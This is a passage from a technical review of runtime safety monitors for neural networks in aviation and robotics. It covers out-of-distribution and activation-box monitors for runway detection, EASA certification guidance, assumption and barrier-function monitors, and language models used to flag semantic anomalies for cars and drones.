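| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected 39% of the images the network handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

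The last column is more discouraging, because only the box monitor clearly singled out the network's errors. The network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20%. The ODD and OOD monitors scored only slightly higher, and on a test set of this size the difference could be due to chance. The network's error rate was 22% outside the cone and 20% inside it, so leaving the stated conditions made little difference.

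The monitors' separate safety gains add up to 12.7%, while using them together gives a gain of 9.7%. Dario and colleagues regard these figures as nearly equal and take that as evidence that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence that each kind of monitor detects its own type of problem, because monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors.

Inside the ODD exactly one runway should be visible, so an empty output is proof of an error. A simple alarm for empty outputs might have caught about as many errors as the three monitors together, without any false alarms on this test set. Every test image contains one runway, and the published precision (0.869) and recall (0.781) imply that the network drew no box in roughly 200 images or more. The exact number is uncertain because the recall implies slightly more errors than the stated 20.2%. The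 activation monitor examines the activations behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine in these images. It caught only about 88 errors in total, so it must have let most of these images pass.

### Results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with extra brightness, fog, two kinds of blur and random noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so they tested only the OOD and box monitors. These are four of the fifteen results, as shares of all images:

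| Corruption | Network errors | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: correct images rejected | Boxes: errors caught | Boxes: correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

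The OOD monitor caught most errors under most corruptions, largely because it rejected most images. Under strong noise it rejected every image, which is reasonable because the network got four out of five wrong. In medium fog it rejected 79% of the images, although the network got 74% right. Dario and colleagues accept these unnecessary rejections because they expect such conditions to be rare.

The OOD monitor's four simple measurements can miss frosted blur. At medium strength, the blur almost doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor rejected about as many images as it did on the ordinary test set and caught fewer than one in six of the network's errors.

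The box monitor failed badly on noisy images. At the highest noise strength, the network was wrong on only 36% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 82% of all images, so rejecting images at random would have worked better. This is probably because noise often makes the network fail to detect the runway, which again leaves the monitor without activations to check.

### Novelty or error

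Guérin and colleagues, who want monitors judged by the errors they catch, also define this target formally. The scope of a network f is the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer Ω(x):

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others. D_f has a clear boundary, which the definition of OOD lacks. D_f also differs from network to network, whereas an OOD detector has the same target for every network trained on the same data.

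A monitor's ranking can depend on whether it is tested on finding unfamiliar images or on finding errors. Guérin and colleagues tested six real monitors both ways, in the same 54 scenarios they used to simulate a perfect OOD detector. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out at finding unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor by the usual OOD tests could therefore pick the wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, also treats errors as what a monitor should detect.

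One argument for out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors is that engineers can measure errors only on images for which they know the right answer. A monitor that does well on those images may fail under conditions that nobody has collected or labelled. An OOD monitor needs no labelled errors, so it can reject kinds of images its designers never considered. The landing study partly supports this argument. The box monitor did better on ordinary images, but the OOD monitor caught far more errors under most corruptions, even though no one had shown it a corrupted image beforehand.

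Guérin and colleagues' position allows for this, since they recommend including unfamiliar images in tests for errors. Three of the four researchers on that paper also worked on the landing study, which keeps an OOD monitor and scores it by the errors it catches. The remaining disagreement is about how many correct outputs a system should discard as a precaution. The reply is also limited because, as frosted blur shows, an OOD monitor covers unlabelled errors only if they come with a change it measures.

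### When unfamiliarity can be learned

A better detector might seem to need only more training images. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that this isn't generally true, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) develops the theory further. Suppose a share π of the images in operation is unfamiliar. Leaving aside how well the system classifies familiar images, a detector's risk is

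(1 − π) × P(alarm, if familiar) + π × P(no alarm, if unfamiliar).

The learning algorithm receives only familiar images. OOD detection is learnable if, as the number of these images grows, the algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk that any detector of its type could achieve. The same rate of approach must hold for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

This is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar images may overlap without restriction. For example, suppose a tenth of the training images are hazy and π is 0.5. At one airport, none of the unfamiliar images are hazy, so the best detector accepts hazy images, and rejecting them adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the risk. At another, all the unfamiliar images are hazy, so accepting hazy images adds 0.5 to the risk and rejecting them adds 0.05. The training images are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to treat haze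 the same way at both airports and will be wrong at one of them, however many training images it has.

Learning can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar activations don't overlap. Suppose a monitor may use only one box, and the familiar activations form two equal clusters with a gap between them. If the unfamiliar activations are far away, the best box contains both clusters. If they are all in the gap, that box misses them all and has a risk of 0.5, while a box around one cluster has a risk of 0.25. The familiar data don't show which box is better. Allowing a second box solves this case, but a similar problem provably exists for any type of detector of limited complexity when the number of possible inputs is infinite.

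These results show that no single method can learn from familiar data alone and come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input. But the 2024 paper identifies several restricted settings where learning is possible. The landing monitor could detect strong noise because such noise greatly changes the image properties that the monitor measures. The designers supplied knowledge about the likely unfamiliar images when they chose those properties.

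*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker definition that allows the number of training images needed to vary from case to case. This is less useful for certification, because engineers may not know in advance how many images their case needs. It also can't help with the hazy images, since the two airports produce identical training data however many images there are.

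Monitors that target errors have the same problem. A box monitor fitted only to correct outputs is built without information about where the wrong ones lie, so it also relies on an assumption about them.

### What the survey of perception monitors concludes

In a 2025 survey, Ferreira and colleagues found that current research doesn't support firm conclusions about which detectors work. Researchers use different tests, and their results conflict. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. Monitors based on softmax scores need little computation and have shown promise at finding unfamiliar images, but they appear to do worse at finding actual errors. Researchers haven't agreed on which layer to use for monitors of internal activations.

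The survey recommends combining monitors and matching each one to a threat identified in a safety analysis. It cites an aircraft taxiing system with four monitors, which used other sensors, conventional image processing and input reconstruction. In tests, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the neural network would have steered it off.

Ferreira and colleagues also criticise how little attention researchers give to what happens after an alarm. The usual responses are to brake or to hand control to a person, who may react too slowly. An aircraft on final approach can't brake to a stop, so a landing monitor needs a different fallback, such as a go-around. The survey concludes that certification requires engineers to establish how perception errors affect the safety of the whole system, and calls this an unsolved problem.

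### Aviation guidance on monitoring

EASA is still developing its guidance. In March 2024, it published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which it describes as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive or detailed guidance. EASA published the newest version, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). This version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA separately proposed formal specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act.

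Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, summarise the certification guidance on monitoring as requiring operators to supervise the environmental conditions during operation and check whether those conditions match the training distribution. These two requirements correspond to the ODD and OOD monitors in the landing study. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask more broadly how the applicant will detect and manage declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An applicant would need evidence about errors to answer this question.

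The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively check a learned system's behaviour, and it uses the ODD instead of tracing each output to a written requirement. For some highly automated systems, EASA proposes an independent "operational oversight system" to take over monitoring from a human.

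This approach relies heavily on the ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write that EASA's guidelines require developers to show that they have covered it completely, with no critical gaps, and that existing methods struggle to do this when there are many parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component. The landing study illustrates both difficulties. Its ODD excludes fog, but its ODD monitor has no weather data, and even a perfect check of the approach cone would have missed more than three-quarters of the network's errors.

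## Checking during operation that a safety proof still applies

A safety proof made at design time rests on assumptions, which are natural to monitor during operation. Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a bridge between a model and the real system, because what engineers have proved about the model is true of the system if the assumptions hold. An alarm about an assumption identifies a proof that may no longer apply, whereas an alarm about an unusual image leaves open whether the image matters for safety. The system can still be safe when an assumption is broken, so engineers also need to know how often a broken assumption leads to a failure.

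### An underwater vehicle and its assumptions

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues apply this idea to an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. The vehicle was a test case in the same DARPA programme as TaxiNet. Its forward sonar detects obstacles, and its side sonar measures the distance and direction of the pipeline. Neural networks process the data from both sonars and steer the vehicle.

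The researchers verified a model of the vehicle with Verisig, a tool that computes all the states a system with a neural-network controller can reach. The network that locates the pipeline was too complex to include, so they assumed a limit on its errors. The paper lists six assumptions:

- **A1:** The vehicle is in a state from which the verification succeeded.
- **A2:** It responds to commands as the model predicts.
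- **A3:** The error in the measured distance to an obstacle is within a limit.
- **A4:** The errors in the pipeline's distance and direction are within limits.
- **A5:** The detector misses no obstacles.
- **A6:** The detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

A monitor that always required all six would raise needless alarms. If the detector reports an obstacle, A5 is irrelevant. If it reports none, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. The proof therefore applies if

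(no obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6).

The formula printed in the paper swaps A5 and A6, contrary to the paper's own explanation.

Most of these assumptions refer to true distances, which the vehicle cannot observe directly. Each monitor therefore outputs a confidence, an estimate of the probability that its assumption holds given the readings so far. A composition function combines the confidences according to the formula.

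### What follows when an assumption fails

The proof shows that the vehicle is safe if the assumptions hold. To predict failures, engineers also need the vehicle to be usually unsafe if they don't. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, express this with two numbers:

- **e₁ measures the model.** Among real runs that the model cannot reproduce, the share of safe ones is at most e₁.
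- **e₂ measures the assumptions.** Among runs that the model can reproduce but that violate the assumptions, the share of safe ones is at most e₂.

Every run outside the proof belongs to one of these groups. If q is the share of such runs that the model cannot reproduce, then

P(safe, if the assumptions fail) ≤ q·e₁ + (1 − q)·e₂ ≤ e₁ + e₂.

If e₁ is 0.04 and e₂ is 0.10, their sum implies that at most 14% of the runs outside the proof are safe. The middle expression is a weighted average, so it gives a tighter limit of 10%, the larger of the two numbers.

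A small sum means that few alarms about broken assumptions are unnecessary. A proof that assumed noiseless sensors would score badly on this measure, because almost every real run would violate that assumption and many would still be safe. Engineers can lower e₁ and e₂ by verifying a broader model under weaker assumptions, but this is harder.

The two numbers also limit the error of the final estimate. If the combined confidence differs from the true probability of the assumptions by e₃ on average, it differs from the probability of safety by at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Overconfidence is easier to control because every run that satisfies the assumptions is safe. A monitor that never overstates the probability of the assumptions therefore never overstates the probability of safety, whatever e₁ and e₂ are.

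### Calibration and dependence

These bounds require calibrated monitors. When a calibrated monitor outputs 0.8, the assumption holds 80% of the time. Raw outputs are often miscalibrated, so Ruchkin and colleagues corrected each monitor with a standard formula fitted to runs in which they knew whether the assumption held.

If two assumptions must both hold, the simplest way to combine their confidences is to multiply them, which is correct if the assumptions are independent. Two confidences of 0.9 give 0.81. The true probability that both hold is 0.9 if murky water breaks them at the same times and 0.8 if they never fail together, so the product can be too low or slightly too high.

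Dependence between failures is more dangerous when the system needs only one of two redundant sensors. If each works with probability 0.9 and they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If murky water disables both together, that figure falls to 90%, and the chance of losing both is 10% instead of 1%. A blurred sonar image can cause a missed obstacle, a false obstacle and a wrong distance, so the position paper recommends monitoring all the assumptions about one component together.

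Multiplying the outputs of calibrated monitors may not give a calibrated probability. Suppose two monitors each estimate the probability that an assumption holds, and each estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. When the product of their outputs is 0.9, the theory guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least (0.9 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.72. When the product is 0.5, the guarantee falls to about 0.20. These bounds also depend on independence conditions that the researchers checked only in their experiments.

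### The pipeline test

In the main test, a simulated vehicle headed towards the pipeline and had to turn sharply before it came within 10 m. The vehicle was safe if it stayed between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were in the verified region (A1). The other checked whether its last four observations matched the model (A2).

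Ruchkin and colleagues collected 194 runs. They tuned the monitors on half of the data and tested them on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. In the table, separation is the probability that a monitor is more confident at a randomly chosen safe moment than at a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

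| Monitor | Average calibration error | Largest overconfidence | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Response to commands | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
| Product squared | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

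All the combinations separated safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone, though most of the gains over the position monitor were small. The last two methods did best, but they need data from both monitors running together. The others allow separate teams to develop and calibrate each monitor.

Squaring the product removed the overconfidence but more than doubled the average error. Penalising overconfidence during calibration similarly reduced the plain product's largest overconfidence from 0.184 to −0.08 but raised its average error from 0.107 to 0.31. In a second test, with a simulated car that had to climb a hill, the same penalty barely changed the product's overconfidence. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision on safety.

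Calibration also depends on how common faults are. Suppose the second monitor outputs 0.5 in the test, where a third of the fins stick. If fins stick in only 1% of missions at sea, the same readings imply a 98% probability that the fin works. A monitor calibrated in the simulator would therefore raise far too many alarms at sea.

### Computing what a neural network must get right

Engineers can compute which outputs of a perception network keep the system safe, rather than guess an error limit for the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* does this for an aircraft steered by TaxiNet. The approach resembles IEM, but its assumption is about the network's outputs rather than the surroundings.

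The researchers model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a state machine. They treat the camera, the network and the weather as unknown, so the network may output any estimate at any step. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. In the smallest version, position and heading each have three bands (left, centre and right), which gives nine possible estimates. The algorithm works as follows:

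1. It marks every state in which the aircraft breaks a limit as an error.
2. It also marks states that lead to an error before the network produces another estimate.
3. It hides the aircraft's true position and groups the states that the same sequence of estimates can lead to. If one state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
4. It removes the error groups. The sequences of estimates that remain are the ones that guarantee safety.

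The result is the weakest condition that a monitor can check from the estimates alone. If the monitor also received the true position, the condition could be weaker.

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, but the network reports it is on the left. The controller turns right, and the aircraft moves into the right band, pointing right. The monitor accepts this error because the aircraft is still within its limits. If the network reports "left" again, another right turn would break the heading limit, so the monitor raises an alarm before the controller acts. A report of "centre, pointing right" would also be wrong, but the monitor would accept it because the controller would respond by turning left.

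The monitor can track the aircraft without access to the camera image or the true position. In this model the starting position is known and each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way, so the sequence of estimates determines where the aircraft is. Consistent with this, the smallest version of the monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. With 101 position bands, the monitor has 301 states and the calculation takes about 82 seconds.

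The guarantee covers any error the network can make, in any weather, but it depends on the model of the aircraft's motion. If a gust or a slippery surface makes the aircraft move differently than the model predicts, the monitor's calculated position will be wrong, and the estimates may not show the error. Engineers would need a second monitor to check the motion model, like the one that checks the underwater vehicle's response to commands.

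The researchers also estimated how often the monitor would raise an alarm, using TaxiNet's results on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was in the left band, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. The probability of an alarm approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. In their model, an alarm aborts the operation, so the aircraft stays safe but rarely finishes a long run.

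### Barrier functions

The proofs so far computed the states a system can reach. A barrier function can replace this calculation with a condition on single steps. For a system with random disturbances, it assigns a number B(x) to each state x such that:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is no higher than its current value.

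From a starting state x₀, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B(x₀). Suppose each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, and let p be the probability that a run has stopped by some later time. B is at least 1 for the stopped runs and at least 0 for the others, so its average at that time is at least p. That average cannot have risen above B(x₀), so p is at most B(x₀).

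*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple test system. At each step, a number x is multiplied by 1 − x² and by a random factor drawn uniformly from −1 to 2. The system is safe while x is between −1 and 1. For B(x) = x², the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never above x² in the safe region. A run that starts at x = 0.2, where B is 0.04, therefore has at most a 4% chance of becoming unsafe. This bound is cautious, because a step from the safe region can never take x more than about 0.77 from zero.

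For complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network as the barrier function. The network's design can ensure the first two conditions, but training on samples doesn't ensure the third. In another of their systems, Cao and colleagues found a state where the third condition failed because the learned value was at most 0.127 and its expected next value was at least 0.132. A barrier function that is valid at first can also become invalid when the disturbances change.

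### Evidence against a barrier function

Cao and colleagues' October 2026 monitor tests the third condition during operation. It needs the barrier function and the observed states, but no model of how the system moves:

1. The evidence M starts at 1.
2. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ of zero or more, using only past observations.
3. After the step, it multiplies M by 1 + λ × (new barrier value − old barrier value).
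4. It raises an alarm if M reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

With a stake of 4, a rise in the barrier value from 0.20 to 0.25 multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and a fall from 0.20 to 0.15 multiplies it by 0.8. The stake may not exceed 1 divided by the current barrier value, so the evidence cannot become negative.

While the barrier condition holds, the expected change in B is zero or less, so the evidence cannot grow on average, whatever the stakes. If p is the probability that the evidence ever reaches 100, and the monitor stops when it does, the average evidence is at least 100p. That average cannot exceed the starting value of 1, so p is at most 1%. This is Ville's inequality, and the same argument bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

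The 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole run, so engineers can check the evidence after every step and stop at any time. Repeating a conventional 1% test after every step could make that chance much higher. The guarantee applies to each run separately, so a thousand runs could produce ten false alarms on average.

The stakes affect only how quickly the evidence grows. Cao and colleagues set the stake by dividing a sum of recent changes in B by a sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight. The stake is zero while the first sum is negative, so the monitor doesn't lose evidence when B is falling.

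They tested it with α = 5%, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. With valid barrier functions, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. With two invalid barrier functions, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting states. With a simpler monitor, which used the barrier value divided by its starting value as evidence, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from only 18% and 24% of starting states.

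An alarm alone is weak evidence of immediate danger. In one test, a new disturbance invalidated a barrier function. In a stricter version of the test, which required more evidence early in the run, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, although the system never became unsafe. With a second invalid barrier function, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

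### A robot arm with faulty commands

Cao and colleagues also monitored a simulated robot arm controlled by a large neural network that follows written instructions. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack, and it was considered unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. For each task, they trained a barrier function on 20 runs without faults, then introduced faults by rotating the arm's commands, pushing it with a constant force or making it ignore small movements.

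Without the monitor, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints, it left in 19. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults. When an alarm preceded an exit, the median lead time was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

To raise alarms sooner, this monitor used an alarm threshold that started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end of the run. With this threshold, the guarantee permits false alarms in up to 27% of runs, compared with 10% for a constant threshold of 10. With the constant threshold, 40 runs became unsafe despite the monitor.

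In many of the missed exits, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, too fast for the monitor to raise an alarm. This is partly because the stakes are capped, so if B rises at every step, the evidence cannot grow by a larger factor than B does. If B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, the evidence can grow at most tenfold. With an alarm threshold of 20, the system can then reach the unsafe region without an alarm, even if the barrier function is plainly wrong. Cao and colleagues state that their monitor detects evidence against the barrier condition and doesn't predict when the system will become unsafe.

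### Testing the model behind a proof

The same kind of bet can test a whole model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves left or right along a line. The proof assumes each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, but unknown to the engineers, a wind from the left raises that to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left.

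For each move to the right, the monitor multiplies its evidence by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Even at the highest success rate the model allows, the expected factor is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the false-alarm guarantee applies. In the wind, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by 0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045 per move, so the evidence would reach 100 after roughly 100 moves to the right.

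A monitor that recorded only whether moves succeeded could miss the wind altogether while still meeting its false-alarm guarantee. If the agent moves left and right equally often, the overall success rate is still 75%, in the middle of the permitted range.

Kurečka and colleagues therefore analyze detection speed separately. Their monitor averages the evidence from many betting strategies, and they prove that in the long run it gathers evidence at least as fast as any single fixed strategy of the same type. The proof doesn't limit how long an alarm can take, and it doesn't help if no strategy of that type can detect the mismatch. In 925 tests across 23 environments, the monitor detected mismatches considerably faster than earlier methods.

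Other researchers use bets to test the premises of statistical guarantees. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) tests whether new data still resemble a fixed calibration sample, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* tests whether a system's error rate has risen too far.

### Verifying only the region ahead

A monitor with a model of the system can find places where a barrier function fails before the system reaches them. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify a neural barrier function during operation, but only in the region just ahead of the system. This takes much less computation than checking the whole space. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has a trillion points, while a single path through the same space may need only about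 100.

Their systems have no random disturbances, so they use a different kind of barrier function. It is negative in unsafe states, and its conditions ensure that a system that starts with a value of zero or more never falls below zero. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. It needs the equations of motion and limits on the commands, but not the controller itself.
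2. If the region contains no unsafe states, the monitor continues to the next step.
3. Otherwise it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a place where the barrier function is zero.
4. It checks the barrier conditions there and in neighbouring parts of the region. The network is built from linear pieces, so each check is a small set of linear inequalities.
5. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

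The system keeps moving while the checks run. If observations arrive every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 5 seconds, the monitor must look 5.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that whenever such a monitor has raised no alarm, the barrier conditions hold along the system's path for the next 5 seconds.

The test simulated a satellite approaching another in orbit, with three variables for position and three for velocity. A conventional verifier proved two small barrier networks correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It gave no answer within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor found violations in that network in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the proof requires every check to finish in time, and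 an average doesn't establish that.

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor rules out misses if its model and timing are correct, but it sets no limit on false alarms. The region it checks ahead of the satellite includes states the satellite will never reach, and it grows as the monitor looks further ahead, so a violation anywhere in it can stop a satellite whose actual path is safe. Cao and colleagues' betting monitor does limit false alarms and needs no model of the system's motion, but it doesn't limit misses.

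A shorter lookahead reduces these alarms but leaves the fallback less time to act. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that when a satellite is near the edge of the certified region, the alarm may come too late for the fallback to recover it. They add that the monitor may have to check many more pieces of the network there, when it has the least time to do so.

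## Large pretrained models as monitors for robots

The robot arm's barrier monitor worked only because engineers had defined the unsafe region in advance. Some dangerous scenes are hard to define in advance because every object in them is familiar and only the combination is odd. Tesla's Autopilot has disengaged because of switched-off traffic lights on a truck, and Tesla cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such scenes semantic anomalies and look for them with a large language model. Because the model was trained on a vast general collection of text, it may have learned that a traffic light on a truck doesn't control traffic.

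### Familiar objects in unusual places

In these scenes, the car's vision network can correctly detect a traffic light, but the car then makes the error of responding to it even though the light doesn't control any traffic. A detector based on the network's uncertainty misses this error because the network has made no mistake, and a detector that compares the image with normal driving misses it because the road looks ordinary.

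Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to classify driving scenes as normal or anomalous from text descriptions. Twice a second, a vision network listed the objects in the camera image and their locations. Before classifying the scene, the prompt had the model answer four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt included a worked example in which the car might mistake a pedestrian's green balloon for a green light.

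The researchers tested this monitor in a driving simulator, where all the anomalies made the unmonitored car stop in unsafe places. They compared it with a detector that measures the vision network's uncertainty and with the Mahalanobis distance from normal driving images:

| | Language model | Network uncertainty | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard, caught | 94% | 13% | 31% |
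| Traffic light on a truck, caught | 84% | 63% | 47% |
| Strange object, such as an elephant, caught | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| All 50 anomalies, caught | 92% | 30% | 48% |
| Normal observations with a false alarm | 22% | 7% | 21% |

The monitor was credited with catching an anomaly if it raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view, which favours monitors that raise many alarms. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 22% of its checks would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But the Mahalanobis detector raised almost as many false alarms as the language model and caught only half as many anomalies, so the counting method probably doesn't fully explain why the language model caught more.

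At ordinary traffic lights, the language model raised a false alarm in 46% of checks, or nearly once a second. Many of the errors came from the vision network, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When given correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

The language model could not replace a check on the vision network. In ordinary scenes, it caught only 9% of the errors made by the car's object detector, while the uncertainty-based detector caught 80% at a similar false alarm rate.

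### A fast check and a slow decision

A language model that writes out its reasoning can take several seconds, which is too long for a moving robot. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore divide the work into two stages:

1. Before deployment, engineers collect descriptions of normal scenes. A language model turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
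2. During operation, the monitor computes the embedding of the current scene and compares it with the stored ones. It raises an alarm if the scene is less similar to them than about 95% of the normal scenes are to one another.
3. The alarm starts a slower model, which receives the description and a list of possible interventions. It either lets the robot continue or chooses an intervention.
4. Until the answer arrives, the planner keeps every intervention on the list possible.

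For the last step, the planner computes one path for the mission and one to each recovery region, such as an empty field or a car park. The recovery paths are the same for the first K time steps, where K is the longest wait for the answer that the planner allows for. After an alarm, the robot follows this shared stretch while it waits.

Sinha and colleagues prove that a robot starting with such a set of paths never violates its motion constraints and reaches the chosen recovery region within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. They assume that the planner's model of the robot is correct and that the answer arrives within K steps.

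They measured the delays with an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that a drone can carry. The two GPT models ran remotely. In simulation, the drone flew at about 2.5 m/s, so the last column shows how far it would travel during each delay:

| Component | Mean time | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner | 0.023 s | 0.06 m |
| Vision network that lists objects | 0.025 s | 0.06 m |
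| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 0.028 s | 0.07 m |
| Large embedding model (Mistral) | 0.32 s | 0.8 m |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 3.10 s | 7.8 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.88 s | 47 m |

Suppose the drone is flying at 2.5 m/s and is 9 m from a landing pad when the camera shows another drone parked on it. If it can brake at 1 m/s², it needs 2.5²/(2 × 1) ≈ 3.1 m to stop. The fast check takes about 0.05 seconds, or 13 cm of flight. If the drone flies on while GPT-3.5 generates its answer, it covers another 7.8 m and has 1.1 m left when the correct answer arrives, so it crashes. If it starts braking at the alarm, it stops after 2.5 seconds with 5.7 m to spare and hovers until the answer arrives.

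In 500 simulated scenarios, the two-stage system always reached the recovery region that the slow model chose. An earlier planner that kept a fallback available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a recovery path only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

In simulation, Sinha and colleagues assumed that an answer takes at most 1.5 seconds, but GPT-3.5 took twice as long on average in the hardware tests. The guarantee therefore needs a larger K, the limit on response time, and a lost network connection could delay an answer past any limit. They suggest setting the limit with a field test and leave the choice of an automatic fallback after a timeout to future work.

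The proof also does not cover whether the slow model chooses well. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 with written reasoning called for intervention in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 82% and 28%. The team used the faster but less accurate GPT-3.5 on the real drone.

The slow model also doesn't help if the fast check fails to flag the scene. In driving scenes from the 2023 study, the Mistral embeddings caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. The small model caught only 69% at the same false-alarm rate, and GPT-4 caught 74% with 19% false alarms. These figures come from tests with a perfect list of the objects in view. Embeddings computed directly from the images don't need that list, and they caught 86% with 5% false alarms. But when the stored images came only from other routes, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because the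 monitor reacted to new streets as well as to new dangers.

The real drone handled a few staged situations correctly. It diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and to a holding area when both were occupied. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast alarm, GPT-3.5 classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

### Detecting failures of learned robot policies

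A robot can also fail in an ordinary scene, for example by dropping a cup or reaching into empty space. Its policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, may not explicitly signal the failure.

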